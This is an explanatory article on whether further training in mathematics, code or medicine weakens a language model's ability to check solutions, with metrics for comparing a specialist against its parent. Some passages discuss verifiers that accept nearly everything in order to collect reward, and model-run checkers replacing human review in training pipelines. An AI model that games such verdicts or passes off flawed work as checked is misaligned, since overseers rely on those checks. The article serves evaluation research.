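# Does Domain Specialization Erode a Model's Ability to Verify Work in That Domain?

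## Solving, checking and specialized training

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often train a general model further on a single field, such as mathematics, code or medicine, so that it produces better solutions there. People then use the resulting model for a slightly different task, checking whether an existing solution is correct. The extra training might improve the model's checking, harm it or have no effect. The result depends largely on whether the training exposed the model to the field's material in general or only drilled it in producing answers.

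Suppose a model trained on many worked mathematics solutions is asked whether another model's solution is correct. The problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), turns 208° into −28°, and arrives at cos 28°.

The solution is wrong because the cosine of 180° − θ is *minus* the cosine of θ, and the correct n is 152. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents this problem and its flawed solution as a sample item from a collection of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step. A model could be very good at solving this problem and still miss the mistake. It needs only one path that works, and the false identity need never come up, whereas checking the solution requires it to follow a path it might not have taken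 and notice the one bad line.

### Two jobs for one model

A model is a solver (or "generator" in some papers) when it produces a solution, and a verifier when it judges a given solution. One model can fill both roles. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the solver as a function from problems to solutions, and the verifier as a function from problem–solution pairs to 0 or 1. In the paper's experiments, the model in either role writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer.

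The training signals differ as well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, set the two jobs side by side under one training scheme, and the cosine problem fits into it like this:

| | Solver | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the problem | the problem and a candidate solution |
| Output | a solution that ends in an answer | a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect" |
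| Earns a reward when | the answer matches the reference (152) | the verdict matches the solution's label ("incorrect") |

A correct-or-incorrect verdict is much easier to guess than a numerical answer. If 90% of training solutions are correct, a verifier that always answers "correct" earns 90% of the reward without checking anything. Chen and colleagues remove that shortcut by putting equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in each training batch.

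The word "verifier" can be confusing because papers on this kind of training, including Chen and colleagues', also use it for the small program that compares an answer with the reference. That program exercises no judgment that training could erode, so it is better to call it an "answer checker" and keep "verifier" for the model.

### Three routes to a specialist

A specialist is a model that has had further training on one domain, and its parent is the model it started from. Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from Alibaba, is a useful example because *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Alibaba built it stage by stage. Its parents are the general Qwen2.5 base models, and its siblings are the general chat models that Alibaba made from those same base models.

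Specialization starts with continued pretraining. Developers train the parent model on a large body of domain text with the same objective as before, which *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes as predicting each token from the ones before it. For Qwen2.5-Math, the text came to more than a trillion tokens, including web pages, code snippets, encyclopedia entries, exam questions and synthetic problems with answers. The objective rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that actually came next, whether that token is part of a proof or part of a remark about one. Text like this presumably contains some checking, since people in forums point out each other's sign errors, and a model that learns to predict such remarks may learn something about making them. But that depends on the corpus, and developers are not aiming for it.

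Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example outputs, which for a mathematics specialist are mostly chains of thought. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt, so the model learns only from the response tokens. When the prompt is a problem and the response is a worked solution, the model learns to write solutions. To learn to judge them, it would need examples with the solution in the prompt and the verdict in the response. Yang and colleagues' chain-of-thought set held about 2.5 million samples, and for problems with known answers they selected from the attempts that reached the right answer. Data built this way gives the model examples of good solutions but no bad ones labeled "incorrect".

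Another method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model writes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check identifies which ones succeeded, and training makes attempts like those more likely. In the textbook's example, the problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20. The response ends with 77 in a box, and a program extracts the number, compares it with the reference answer and returns a reward of 1. For code, the check usually runs unit tests.

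In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, the update compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the attempt's reward, and A is its advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the attempt's probability. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The same advantage applies to every token of the attempt.

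*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with a reward for correct final answers and another for putting its reasoning between the right tags. During training, the model began re-examining earlier steps in its chains of thought, although nobody had taught it to. The reward did not depend on whether those checks were sound. Training therefore discourages a sound check when the attempt ends in a wrong answer and reinforces an empty one when the answer is right.

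So none of these routes rewards a model for correct verdicts by default, and developers have to add verdicts to the training data deliberately. Chen and colleagues turn the model's own labelled attempts into new questions of the form "is this right?". *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for proofs, which mathematicians grade as 0, 0.5 or 1. Its initial verifier receives a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the human grade and s′ is the verifier's, multiplied by a format score that is zero if the evaluation lacks the required phrases. The verifier therefore gets no reward for giving a 1 to a proof that mathematicians graded 0, or for giving the correct grade without the required phrases.

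Yang and colleagues instead trained a separate judge. They copied the fine-tuned model, replaced its output layer with one that gives a single score, and trained the copy to rank correct attempts above incorrect ones, using six attempts per problem. The solver later learned from these scores during reinforcement learning, without learning to produce them itself.

This question also concerns general models, not only those with "Math" in the name. According to the textbook, a common recipe by 2026 was to train several domain specialists and then distil them into one general model. Its examples are Kimi K3, which used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4, which used more than ten. If specialization affects a model's ability to check work, general models made this way may inherit that effect.

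### What the verifier reads, and whose work it is

Outcome verification judges a solution by its final answer alone, while process verification judges each step of the written reasoning. The two can disagree. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. Setting x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 gives 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14. A solver could instead write 5x = 6x + 14, get x = −14, and then drop the minus sign. Outcome verification would accept this solution because the final answer is correct, but process verification should reject it because two steps are wrong.

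RLVR would give that attempt full reward. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the reward typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct and carries no direct information about which steps were useful. Shao and colleagues add that many proofs have no final number to compare, so outcome verification isn't available for them.

In Zheng and colleagues' process task, the verifier outputs the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. They stop at the first error because it then becomes unclear whether later steps count as correct. In the cosine solution, the step after the false identity is cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which is true but doesn't help the solution.

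The distinction matters for specialists because a strong solver can verify an outcome without checking the reasoning behind it. It can solve the problem itself, get 152, and reject the other solution's answer of 28 without finding the false identity. Further training on solving could therefore improve a model's verdicts on final answers while its ability to follow someone else's argument stays the same or gets worse.

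It also matters whose solution the verifier is reading. Lu and colleagues distinguish self-verification, in which a model judges its own solutions, from judging solutions by other models in the same family and by models from other families. One reason for the distinction is that the solver and verifier can share errors. A model that tends to produce cos θ = cos(180° − θ) when solving may well accept the same line when checking, whereas a model with different tendencies might catch it. Self-verification also complicates before-and-after comparisons. Specialized training changes both how the model judges and the solutions it judges, so a change in the score could come from either.

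### Four things "erosion" can mean

A report that a specialized model has become worse at checking could mean any of four things, and their remedies have little in common.

The model may have lost the knowledge. In the cosine case, it would then also answer incorrectly if asked directly whether cos 208° equals cos 28°. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. It could happen even in the field the training was supposed to strengthen, because checking also draws on abilities that writing solutions may not exercise, such as reading unfamiliar methods or recognizing common mistakes. Changing the prompt won't restore what the model has lost, so the remedy is more training or a different verifier.

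Alternatively, the model may still have the knowledge but use the wrong threshold for accepting solutions. It would answer the direct question about cos 208° correctly but still accept the flawed solution because it accepts nearly everything. A verifier can also be too strict and reject correct work. Zheng and colleagues score verifiers separately on flawed and correct solutions so that neither an overly critical model nor one that misses errors can look good. The true positive rate and the false positive rate, which are the shares of correct and wrong solutions that a verifier accepts, measure the same two things. A poorly set threshold is a milder problem than lost knowledge because a different prompt or cutoff might correct it.

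When asked for "correct" or "incorrect", a model trained to box numerical answers may instead solve the problem again and box its own answer, such as 152. That answer may be enough to reject the solution, but a program looking for one of the two words won't find a verdict. Lu and colleagues discard outputs that lack a boxed answer; counting them as errors would make the same model look far worse. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns of the opposite problem, where a fine-tuned model scores higher merely because its outputs now fit the required format, with the underlying answers unchanged.

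Finally, the verifier may be as good as before but add less because the solver has improved. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the solver is right half the time. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier accepts 45 correct and 15 wrong, so 75% of what it accepts is correct, 25 points better than the solver alone. If the solver's accuracy rises to 90%, the verifier accepts 81 correct attempts and 3 wrong ones, so about 96% of what it accepts is correct, an improvement of only 6 points. Lu and colleagues call this difference verifier gain, which is precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy. It is the most that accuracy can improve by resampling until the verifier accepts.

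Song and colleagues give the extreme case of a solver with 99% accuracy, where any verifier can add at most one percentage point. They also expect the few remaining errors to be subtle, so the example is probably generous in holding the 30% fixed. Specialized training is meant to improve the solver, so a successful specialist should gain less from self-verification even if its judgment has not suffered. That smaller gain does not itself need fixing.

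### When the model's check replaces a person's

A poor verifier mostly wastes a mathematician's time if she reads every solution anyway, but it can do more harm when nobody reads them. Zheng and colleagues place their work under scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for most people to judge because it approaches or exceeds what people can do. One proposed solution is to have models find the errors, but this works only as well as the models can check.

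Training pipelines already rely on such checks. In the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues replaced all human labelling of proofs with a model-run procedure, after quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The procedure runs the verifier on each proof many times and uses further model runs to confirm any problem it reports. A proof gets the top grade if no run finds a legitimate problem. If the verifier has become too lenient, the proofs whose errors it misses enter the next round of training labelled "correct", and the procedure does not detect the mistake.

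## Deciding whether the domain's work is easier to check than to do

A specialized model can get worse at checking without getting worse at solving only if checking is a different task from solving. The two clearly differ for some work, but sometimes the checker mostly has to redo the work, so the two abilities tend to improve or decline together. A reader can largely determine which case applies by examining the work before running any model.

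### Puzzles, products and facts

3SAT is a standard example of work that is slow to do and quick to check. The solver gets a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables, and must set every variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Fifty variables allow about a quadrillion settings. Good programs skip most of them, but every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list. Sudoku is similar, since the solver may have to guess and backtrack, while the checker reads each row, column and box once, looking for repeats. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly belong to the class NP, and those that a program can also solve quickly belong to the class P.

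Checking a matrix product can take much less work than computing it. Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the schoolbook way takes about n³ multiplications. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that a claimed product C can be checked in on the order of n² steps by picking a random vector x and comparing Cx with A(Bx). If x consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong product passes at most half the time, so twenty repeats cut the risk to about one in a million. Lu and colleagues treat matrix products as work without a checking shortcut because someone who checks the result by recomputing it does the same n³ multiplications. A model can check faster only if it knows Freivalds's method and uses it, so how easy a task is to check depends partly on what the checker has learned.

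A factual question has no such procedure. Rejecting "Lyon" as the capital of France requires the fact that the capital is Paris, and a model that can recall that fact could have answered the question itself.

Checking work can even be harder than doing it. Anyone with a computer can produce a number that is the product of exactly two large primes by picking the primes and multiplying them. Someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm the claim, but if they are also given the primes, the check is easy. The written steps of a mathematical solution help a checker in roughly the same way, which is one reason verifying a full derivation is so different from verifying a bare answer.

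Accepting work can also take more checking than rejecting it. One false line is enough to reject a proof, and most readers can confirm the problem quickly once somebody points to the line. To accept the proof, a reader has to be satisfied with every line. Similarly, security reviewers can usually confirm a reported flaw in a program, but confirming that the program has no flaws is very hard. People who say that work is easy to check are often thinking of confirming a reported flaw, but a verifier that works alone has to find the flaw first.

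### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues turned the intuition into a quantity that one can measure for any pair of models. They call it the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

The solver is f and the verifier is g. J(f) is the solver's expected score, which is its accuracy if right answers count 1 and wrong answers 0. The verifier gives each answer y to a problem x a score û_g(x, y), and the function w turns that score into a weight. The solver's reweighted distribution over answers, f[w(û_g)], comes from multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. In the simplest version, w is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the verifier acts as a filter and the gap is the accuracy after filtering minus the accuracy before. For a single problem with accept-or-reject verdicts, this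 gap equals verifier gain.

The gap is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with correctness among the solver's answers to each problem. A verifier can therefore accept most wrong answers and still produce a positive gap, as long as it accepts right answers at a slightly higher rate.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room that was left for improvement:

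gap_rel(f, g) = average over problems of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Going from 20% to 25% closes about 6% of the distance to a perfect score. Going from 90% to 95% closes half of it.

They measured both quantities on general models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mostly with each model checking its own answers. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. When larger models reasoned before scoring an answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

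Results differed on other tasks. On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for Qwen2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. On 288 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by filtering its own answers, while the 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and did not improve with filtering.

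The Sudoku result is surprising because checking a 4 × 4 grid looks trivial next to checking a word problem, which many mid-sized models could do. Song and colleagues guess, after the fact, that most models' pretraining text included people checking mathematics but not people checking a Sudoku. If they are right, a model has to learn to check work even when checking is easy, and narrow training could remove that skill without affecting the model's ability to solve problems.

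They also trained models repeatedly on answers the models themselves had accepted. Accuracy rose, but the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of all sizes.

These results come from base models from 2023 and 2024, before any chat or reasoning training, and some don't hold for newer models. Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models gain very little from separately checking their own answers, probably because they already check while solving, so the finding that the gap grows with pretraining doesn't apply to them. The difference between kinds of task has held up better, since Lu and colleagues also saw larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall.

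### Hard problems and strong solvers

The same kind of task can be easy or hard to check, depending on the problem and on who wrote the solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tried to separate these influences. They collected 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning questions. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and verifiers. Every model wrote 64 answers to every problem. The verifiers then judged eight from each solver, four right and four wrong when there were enough of each. The researchers counted a problem as easy if the models' average success rate on it was high.

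Verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems, but how often they rejected wrong ones did not clearly vary with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which likely explains the difference in acceptance. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, which leads the verifier to reject a correct solution. Further training on solving should therefore make such a verifier reject fewer correct solutions.

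The solver's strength mattered mainly when its solution was wrong. As the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues kept only problems on which every solver had made at least one mistake, so the stronger solver's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weak solvers tended to write solutions that contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

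That comparison used the same model as the verifier throughout. A specialist that has become better at solving problems may therefore seem worse at judging its own work when only its mistakes have changed.

The verifier's own solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on right and wrong solutions) rose almost linearly with that ability. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. Among models that solved more than about 90% of the easy problems, small differences in solving went with large differences in checking. A specialist with an excellent score in its own domain is in this range, so its score is a poor guide to how well it checks.

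Zhou and colleagues also measured how much filtering helped. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. But on the easiest and hardest problems, and with a strong solver, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. All of these models are old now, but difficulty and solver strength had similar effects with the reasoning models that Zhou and colleagues tried. Longer reasoning did change how verifiers handled wrong solutions.

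### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that a model's ability to recognize a fact differs from its ability to recall it when the model has seen the fact only a few times. The near-zero gap on trivia, by contrast, suggests that the two are one ability.

The researchers invented 150 facts that no model could have seen before, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They then fine-tuned eight models, two sizes from each of four families, on the paraphrases alone. Throughout training, they tested whether each model could supply the missing answer, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

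Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. At some points, verification was well above chance while production was close to zero. More exposure usually closed the gap, except in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers normally watch, fell smoothly throughout and did not reflect these changes.

Davidson and colleagues then continued the training on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models. The new training damaged answering more than checking, the reverse of what one might fear from specialization. But the test covered only single facts, and the new material was a broad mix of statements from Wikipedia, not training in one field. The result doesn't show that a model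 drilled on worked solutions would still notice a bad step in one.

A different failure appeared when the researchers changed a fact. They rewrote every training sentence with a new answer, and the models switched to producing it. But when asked to verify answers, the models accepted both the new one and the old one. Nothing in the training text had contradicted the old answer. A medical model trained on a revised guideline might fail in the same way, recommending the new dose but also approving a prescription for the old one.

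Commercial models show something similar on real facts. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked directly, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. For stock-market closing prices, which get far more coverage, the models were good at both recalling and checking answers in recent years. For lottery numbers, neither ability fully reached that level. More reasoning time did not meaningfully change overall accuracy.

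Davidson and colleagues think that Song and colleagues saw no gap on trivia because the facts were well covered, so recall had already caught up with recognition. That is hard to reconcile with a model that got fewer than half the questions right. The source of the wrong answers may explain more. Song's models were judging their own mistakes, which were already probable enough for them to generate, whereas the wrong answers for Davidson's invented facts came from someone else. A specialist model might be good at rejecting false claims from other sources and still accept its own.

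### How checking can be both easier and harder

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, contradicts the usual assumption that work is easier to check than to do. Across several benchmarks and model families, it finds that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, which include multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

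The paper finds that models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject incorrect ones. They also miss small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions, like the false cosine identity. They verify more accurately when the prompt includes a rubric, an explicit list of what a correct solution must satisfy. This improvement suggests that the models already had some of the missing ability but were applying the wrong standard.

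*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the opposite on open-ended frontier mathematics. Three models wrote solutions and then judged them step by step, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. On nearly all problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly (its solve rate). This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that calls every step correct will agree with the annotators on exactly the share of steps it got right. A model that beats its solve rate may therefore be judging only slightly better than one that approves everything. If most of the steps are wrong, a model can also beat its solve rate by rejecting everything.

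Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems in a domain. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its verdicts are correct 65% of the time, so verifying looks harder than solving. But if the same verdicts are used to filter 100 of the model's answers, 72 right and 12 wrong answers remain, so about 86% of the accepted answers are right. Filtering raises accuracy by about six points, so the same model has a positive generation-verification gap.

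Choosing among candidates is also a more forgiving job than judging one. Davidson and colleagues point to the way researchers on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) write the distinction. If f is the score that a model gives to a statement, picking the true statement from a pair requires only

f(true) > f(false)

while accepting a single true statement requires

f(true) > δ

where δ is a fixed threshold. A model that gives every statement a high score can still rank them perfectly. Shown one false statement by itself, it will accept it. This also muddies comparisons on multiple-choice tests. Answering such a question is itself a choice among candidates, so a model may choose well among four options and judge any one of them badly.

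Random guessing scores 50% on a balanced verification test, so a model that solves fewer than half the problems will look better at verifying than at solving, even if it can't verify at all. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy a model would get by always giving the more common verdict.

Choosing among candidates leaves room for error, but it is still difficult. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave several models the same pools of 32 attempts at tasks that an AI agent performs by typing commands into a computer. It scored their choices on a scale where 0% is equivalent to picking at random and 100% means always picking a successful attempt when the pool contains one. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2, a large model, scored 53%, while the small models scored 28% to 31%. The small models could produce successful attempts but often failed to recognize them in the pool.

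Even the tendency to accept too much depends on whether a model is judging a solution or writing a test for it. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed a task. Every model's programs erred towards rejection, accepting 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejecting 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. Writing such a program means anticipating every acceptable result before seeing any. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) makes the same distinction. It describes judging a given solution as recognition and writing a specification as generation from scratch. A model that writes overly strict tests might still be lenient when it reads solutions, so its score on one job is a poor guide to its score on the other.

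### Sorting a domain's work before any test

A useful question is how good a checker would be if it could only solve the problem again and compare the answers.

For a drug-dose calculation or a contest problem with one numerical answer, a specialized model's solving accuracy would be quite a good guide to its checking ability. Checking the final answer relies on solving the problem, so checking has little room to get worse while solving holds up, at least on problems the model can usually solve. The model may still set its threshold for accepting answers badly or give its verdict in an unusable form. But if it solves these problems well and rejects correct answers to them, lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation.

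Solving the problem again helps a checker much less when there are many acceptable solutions. Two correct programs, two proofs of one theorem or two sound legal arguments can look nothing alike, so the checker has to follow unfamiliar work to the end and notice what is missing. Specialized training has the most room to improve solving more than checking in this kind of work. The same is true of a mathematics problem with a single answer if the reader wants to know whether the *reasoning* is sound. Unit tests or a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) can reduce the risk, because the model's own judgment matters less if they cover the whole requirement.

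Recalling facts and checking them rely on the same knowledge, but the two abilities can fade at different speeds. The evidence so far suggests that recall is more fragile. The main concern is subjects where the right answer changes, such as treatment guidelines, statutes and software interfaces, because a specialized model may give current answers but still accept outdated ones.

Some work has no settled answer to check against. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks whose answer follows from the input, tasks whose answer follows once missing context is supplied, and tasks that no efficient verifier can settle. A diagnosis may belong to the second group if the prompt omits the patient's history, and even a well-trained verifier can do little without that history. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that a verdict on an essay or a piece of advice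 is only an approximate judgment of quality, and that choosing by it raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a correct result. Checking could get much worse on such work, but a decline is hard to establish when experts disagree about the right verdict.

Most domains contain several of these kinds of work. A model specialized in medicine might recompute a dose, confirm a drug interaction and assess a treatment plan within one conversation. Its average score for medicine could stay level while it got worse at assessing treatment plans, so it makes sense, before testing the model, to sort the test items by how one would check them.

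## Testing whether a model has become worse at checking

Once the test items are sorted, the specialist and the model it was trained from judge the same solutions, and the tester counts how often each accepts correct and incorrect ones. Most of the effort goes into making sure that only the training differs between the two runs and choosing a summary number that isn't misleading.

### Finding the true parent

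Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the obvious general chat model to compare with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but the mathematics model was not trained from it. Both were developed separately from the Qwen2.5 *base* models that Yang and colleagues started from. If the general model checks better, the mathematics training may have removed an ability, or the general post-training may have added one that the mathematics model never had. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) also reports that the pretraining text for Qwen2.5 included mathematical data from the Qwen2.5-Math project, so the general model has had some training in the domain too.

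The true parent also has a drawback, because a base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues attribute the Llama 3 base models' poor solving scores to the unfamiliar question-and-answer format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that using the official chat template substantially lowered Qwen2.5 base models' scores on mathematics problems. A base parent may therefore check badly only because of the format, which would hide a real loss in the specialist.

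The cleanest solution is to train a specialist from a chat model that already gives usable verdicts, then compare it with the original. Someone who has only the published models can compare each stage with the one before it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B adds a trillion tokens of mathematical text to the training of Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct then adds training on producing solutions. That last stage also teaches the chat format, so an improvement there may not reflect better judgment.

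### A fixed pool and a pool of the model's own work

Both models should first judge a fixed pool of labelled solutions that other models wrote. About half of the solutions should be wrong, because a natural sample from a strong solver contains so few wrong ones that the false positive rate would be estimated from only a few cases.

Zhou and colleagues used a workable split of four right and four wrong solutions for each solver and problem. When a solver had produced only two right solutions, they kept both and added six wrong ones. Balancing within each problem also prevents a verifier from scoring well by guessing the problem's difficulty instead of following the solution, which it could do if hard problems came mostly with wrong solutions.

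The pool needs several solvers because a verifier's error rates depend on which solver wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions and computed its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The difference was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B, and the 95% interval for the Gemma figure included zero. The judge was therefore moderately useful on Qwen's answers but perhaps no better than chance on Gemma's. Testers should report the rates for each solver as well as the average.

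Evaluators should also remove solutions written by either model under test. Zheng and colleagues collected their 3,400 annotated solutions from twelve models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which wrote 397. For that model, the full collection partly tests how well it checks its own work.

A second pool should test self-verification by having each model solve the same problems several times and judge its own attempts. This is closer to how people use a specialist, but a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to detect, so a rise in false acceptances doesn't necessarily mean the model has become worse at checking.

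Having each model check the other's solutions helps distinguish worse checking from mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose the parent accepts 30% of its own wrong solutions and the specialist accepts 60% of its own. If the parent also accepts 60% of the specialist's wrong solutions, the mistakes have become harder to spot. If the parent accepts only 30% of them, the specialist is worse at checking them, and testing it on the fixed pool will show whether it is also worse at checking other models' work.

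### One prompt, and a separate count of unreadable verdicts

Lu and colleagues gave every verifier the same prompt, in which the model acts as a teacher evaluating a student's answer, reasons step by step, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect" in a box. The sampling settings should match as well, because they can change the result greatly. On grade-school problems, Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight outputs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and it correctly judged 100% of the right solutions and 7.7% of the wrong ones. When they instead took one output, choosing the most probable token at each step, it correctly judged 20.2% of the right solutions and 0% of the wrong ones.

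The first pair of figures comes from a model that accepts nearly everything. The second could come from a model that rejects most solutions and names the wrong step, or from one whose outputs often contain no readable verdict. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two possibilities, so testers also need the valid-verdict rate, the share of outputs that contain a readable judgment in the requested format.

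The way unreadable outputs are counted can affect a verifier's measured score more than the training does. Suppose a verifier reads 100 right solutions, accepts 60, rejects 10 and produces 30 unreadable outputs. Lu and colleagues would drop the 30, for a true positive rate of 86%. Zhou and colleagues would count each as half an acceptance, for 75%. Counting them as errors gives 60%. It is safest to report the share of outputs with a readable verdict alongside the rates calculated from those verdicts, separately for right and wrong solutions. Zhou and colleagues mention models that reach the output limit before giving a verdict, which may well happen more often on long, faulty solutions. Some unreadable verdicts can be repaired, but a report should give the raw count first.

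### From two rates to precision and gain

Each model has a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR) on the pool. Some papers, such as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), use the medical testing terms "sensitivity" for the TPR and "specificity" for 1 − FPR. Changing the proportion of right solutions in the pool doesn't in itself change either rate, because each is calculated from only one class of solution.

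The value of an acceptance does depend on the proportion. Take N solutions from a solver with accuracy p. Of these, pN are right, and the verifier accepts TPR·pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and it accepts FPR·(1 − p)N. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right, so N cancels:

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

Subtracting p gives Lu and colleagues' verifier gain:

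gain = precision − p = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

The denominator is the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts. The gain is positive only if TPR exceeds FPR, and the factor p(1 − p) shrinks it towards zero as the solver's accuracy, p, approaches 1. In terms of odds, the solver determines the odds that a solution is right before the check, p to 1 − p, and the verifier's acceptance multiplies them by TPR/FPR.

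The first two columns show an invented parent model and its specialist, each judging its own work. The third combines the parent's checking ability with the specialist's solving ability, and the last is a program that always prints "correct".

| | Parent | Specialist | Better solver, same checking | Always accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver accuracy p | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
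| FPR | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Raw accuracy of verdicts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.80 |
| Verifier gain | 0.25 | 0.064 | 0.123 | 0 |
| Precision on a balanced pool | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Raw accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − FPR). The specialist accepts wrong solutions twice as often as the parent did, but raw accuracy still rises from 0.80 to 0.84 because wrong solutions, where the specialist does badly, now make up only a fifth of the work. The rise therefore doesn't show that the specialist has become a better checker.

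Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. It falls from 0.80 to 0.675. As a baseline, the always-accept program would score 0.50 in raw accuracy on the parent's work, 30 points below the parent, and 0.80 on the specialist's work, only 4 points below the specialist.

Precision has the same problem as raw accuracy. When each model judges its own solutions, the specialist's precision is 0.864, up from 0.75, mostly because its solutions are better to begin with. On a balanced pool, where p is 0.5 for both models, the specialist's precision is only 0.61, so nearly four in ten of the solutions it accepts are wrong.

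Looking only at verifier gain, which drops from 0.25 to 0.064, is the opposite mistake, because much of that drop comes from the better solver. The third column keeps the parent's checking, and the gain there is still only about 0.12, so about 13 of the 19 points would have been lost even if checking had not changed.

Song and colleagues' relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it, doesn't solve this problem, because it rises from 0.50 to 0.62 with an unchanged verifier. Gain is the right measure for deciding whether a self-check is worth running, but testers need TPR and FPR on the fixed pool to tell whether training damaged the check. The same caution applies to Lu and colleagues' report that self-verification gains fall after reasoning training, although they also saw the FPR rise.

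### Summary scores and what they leave out

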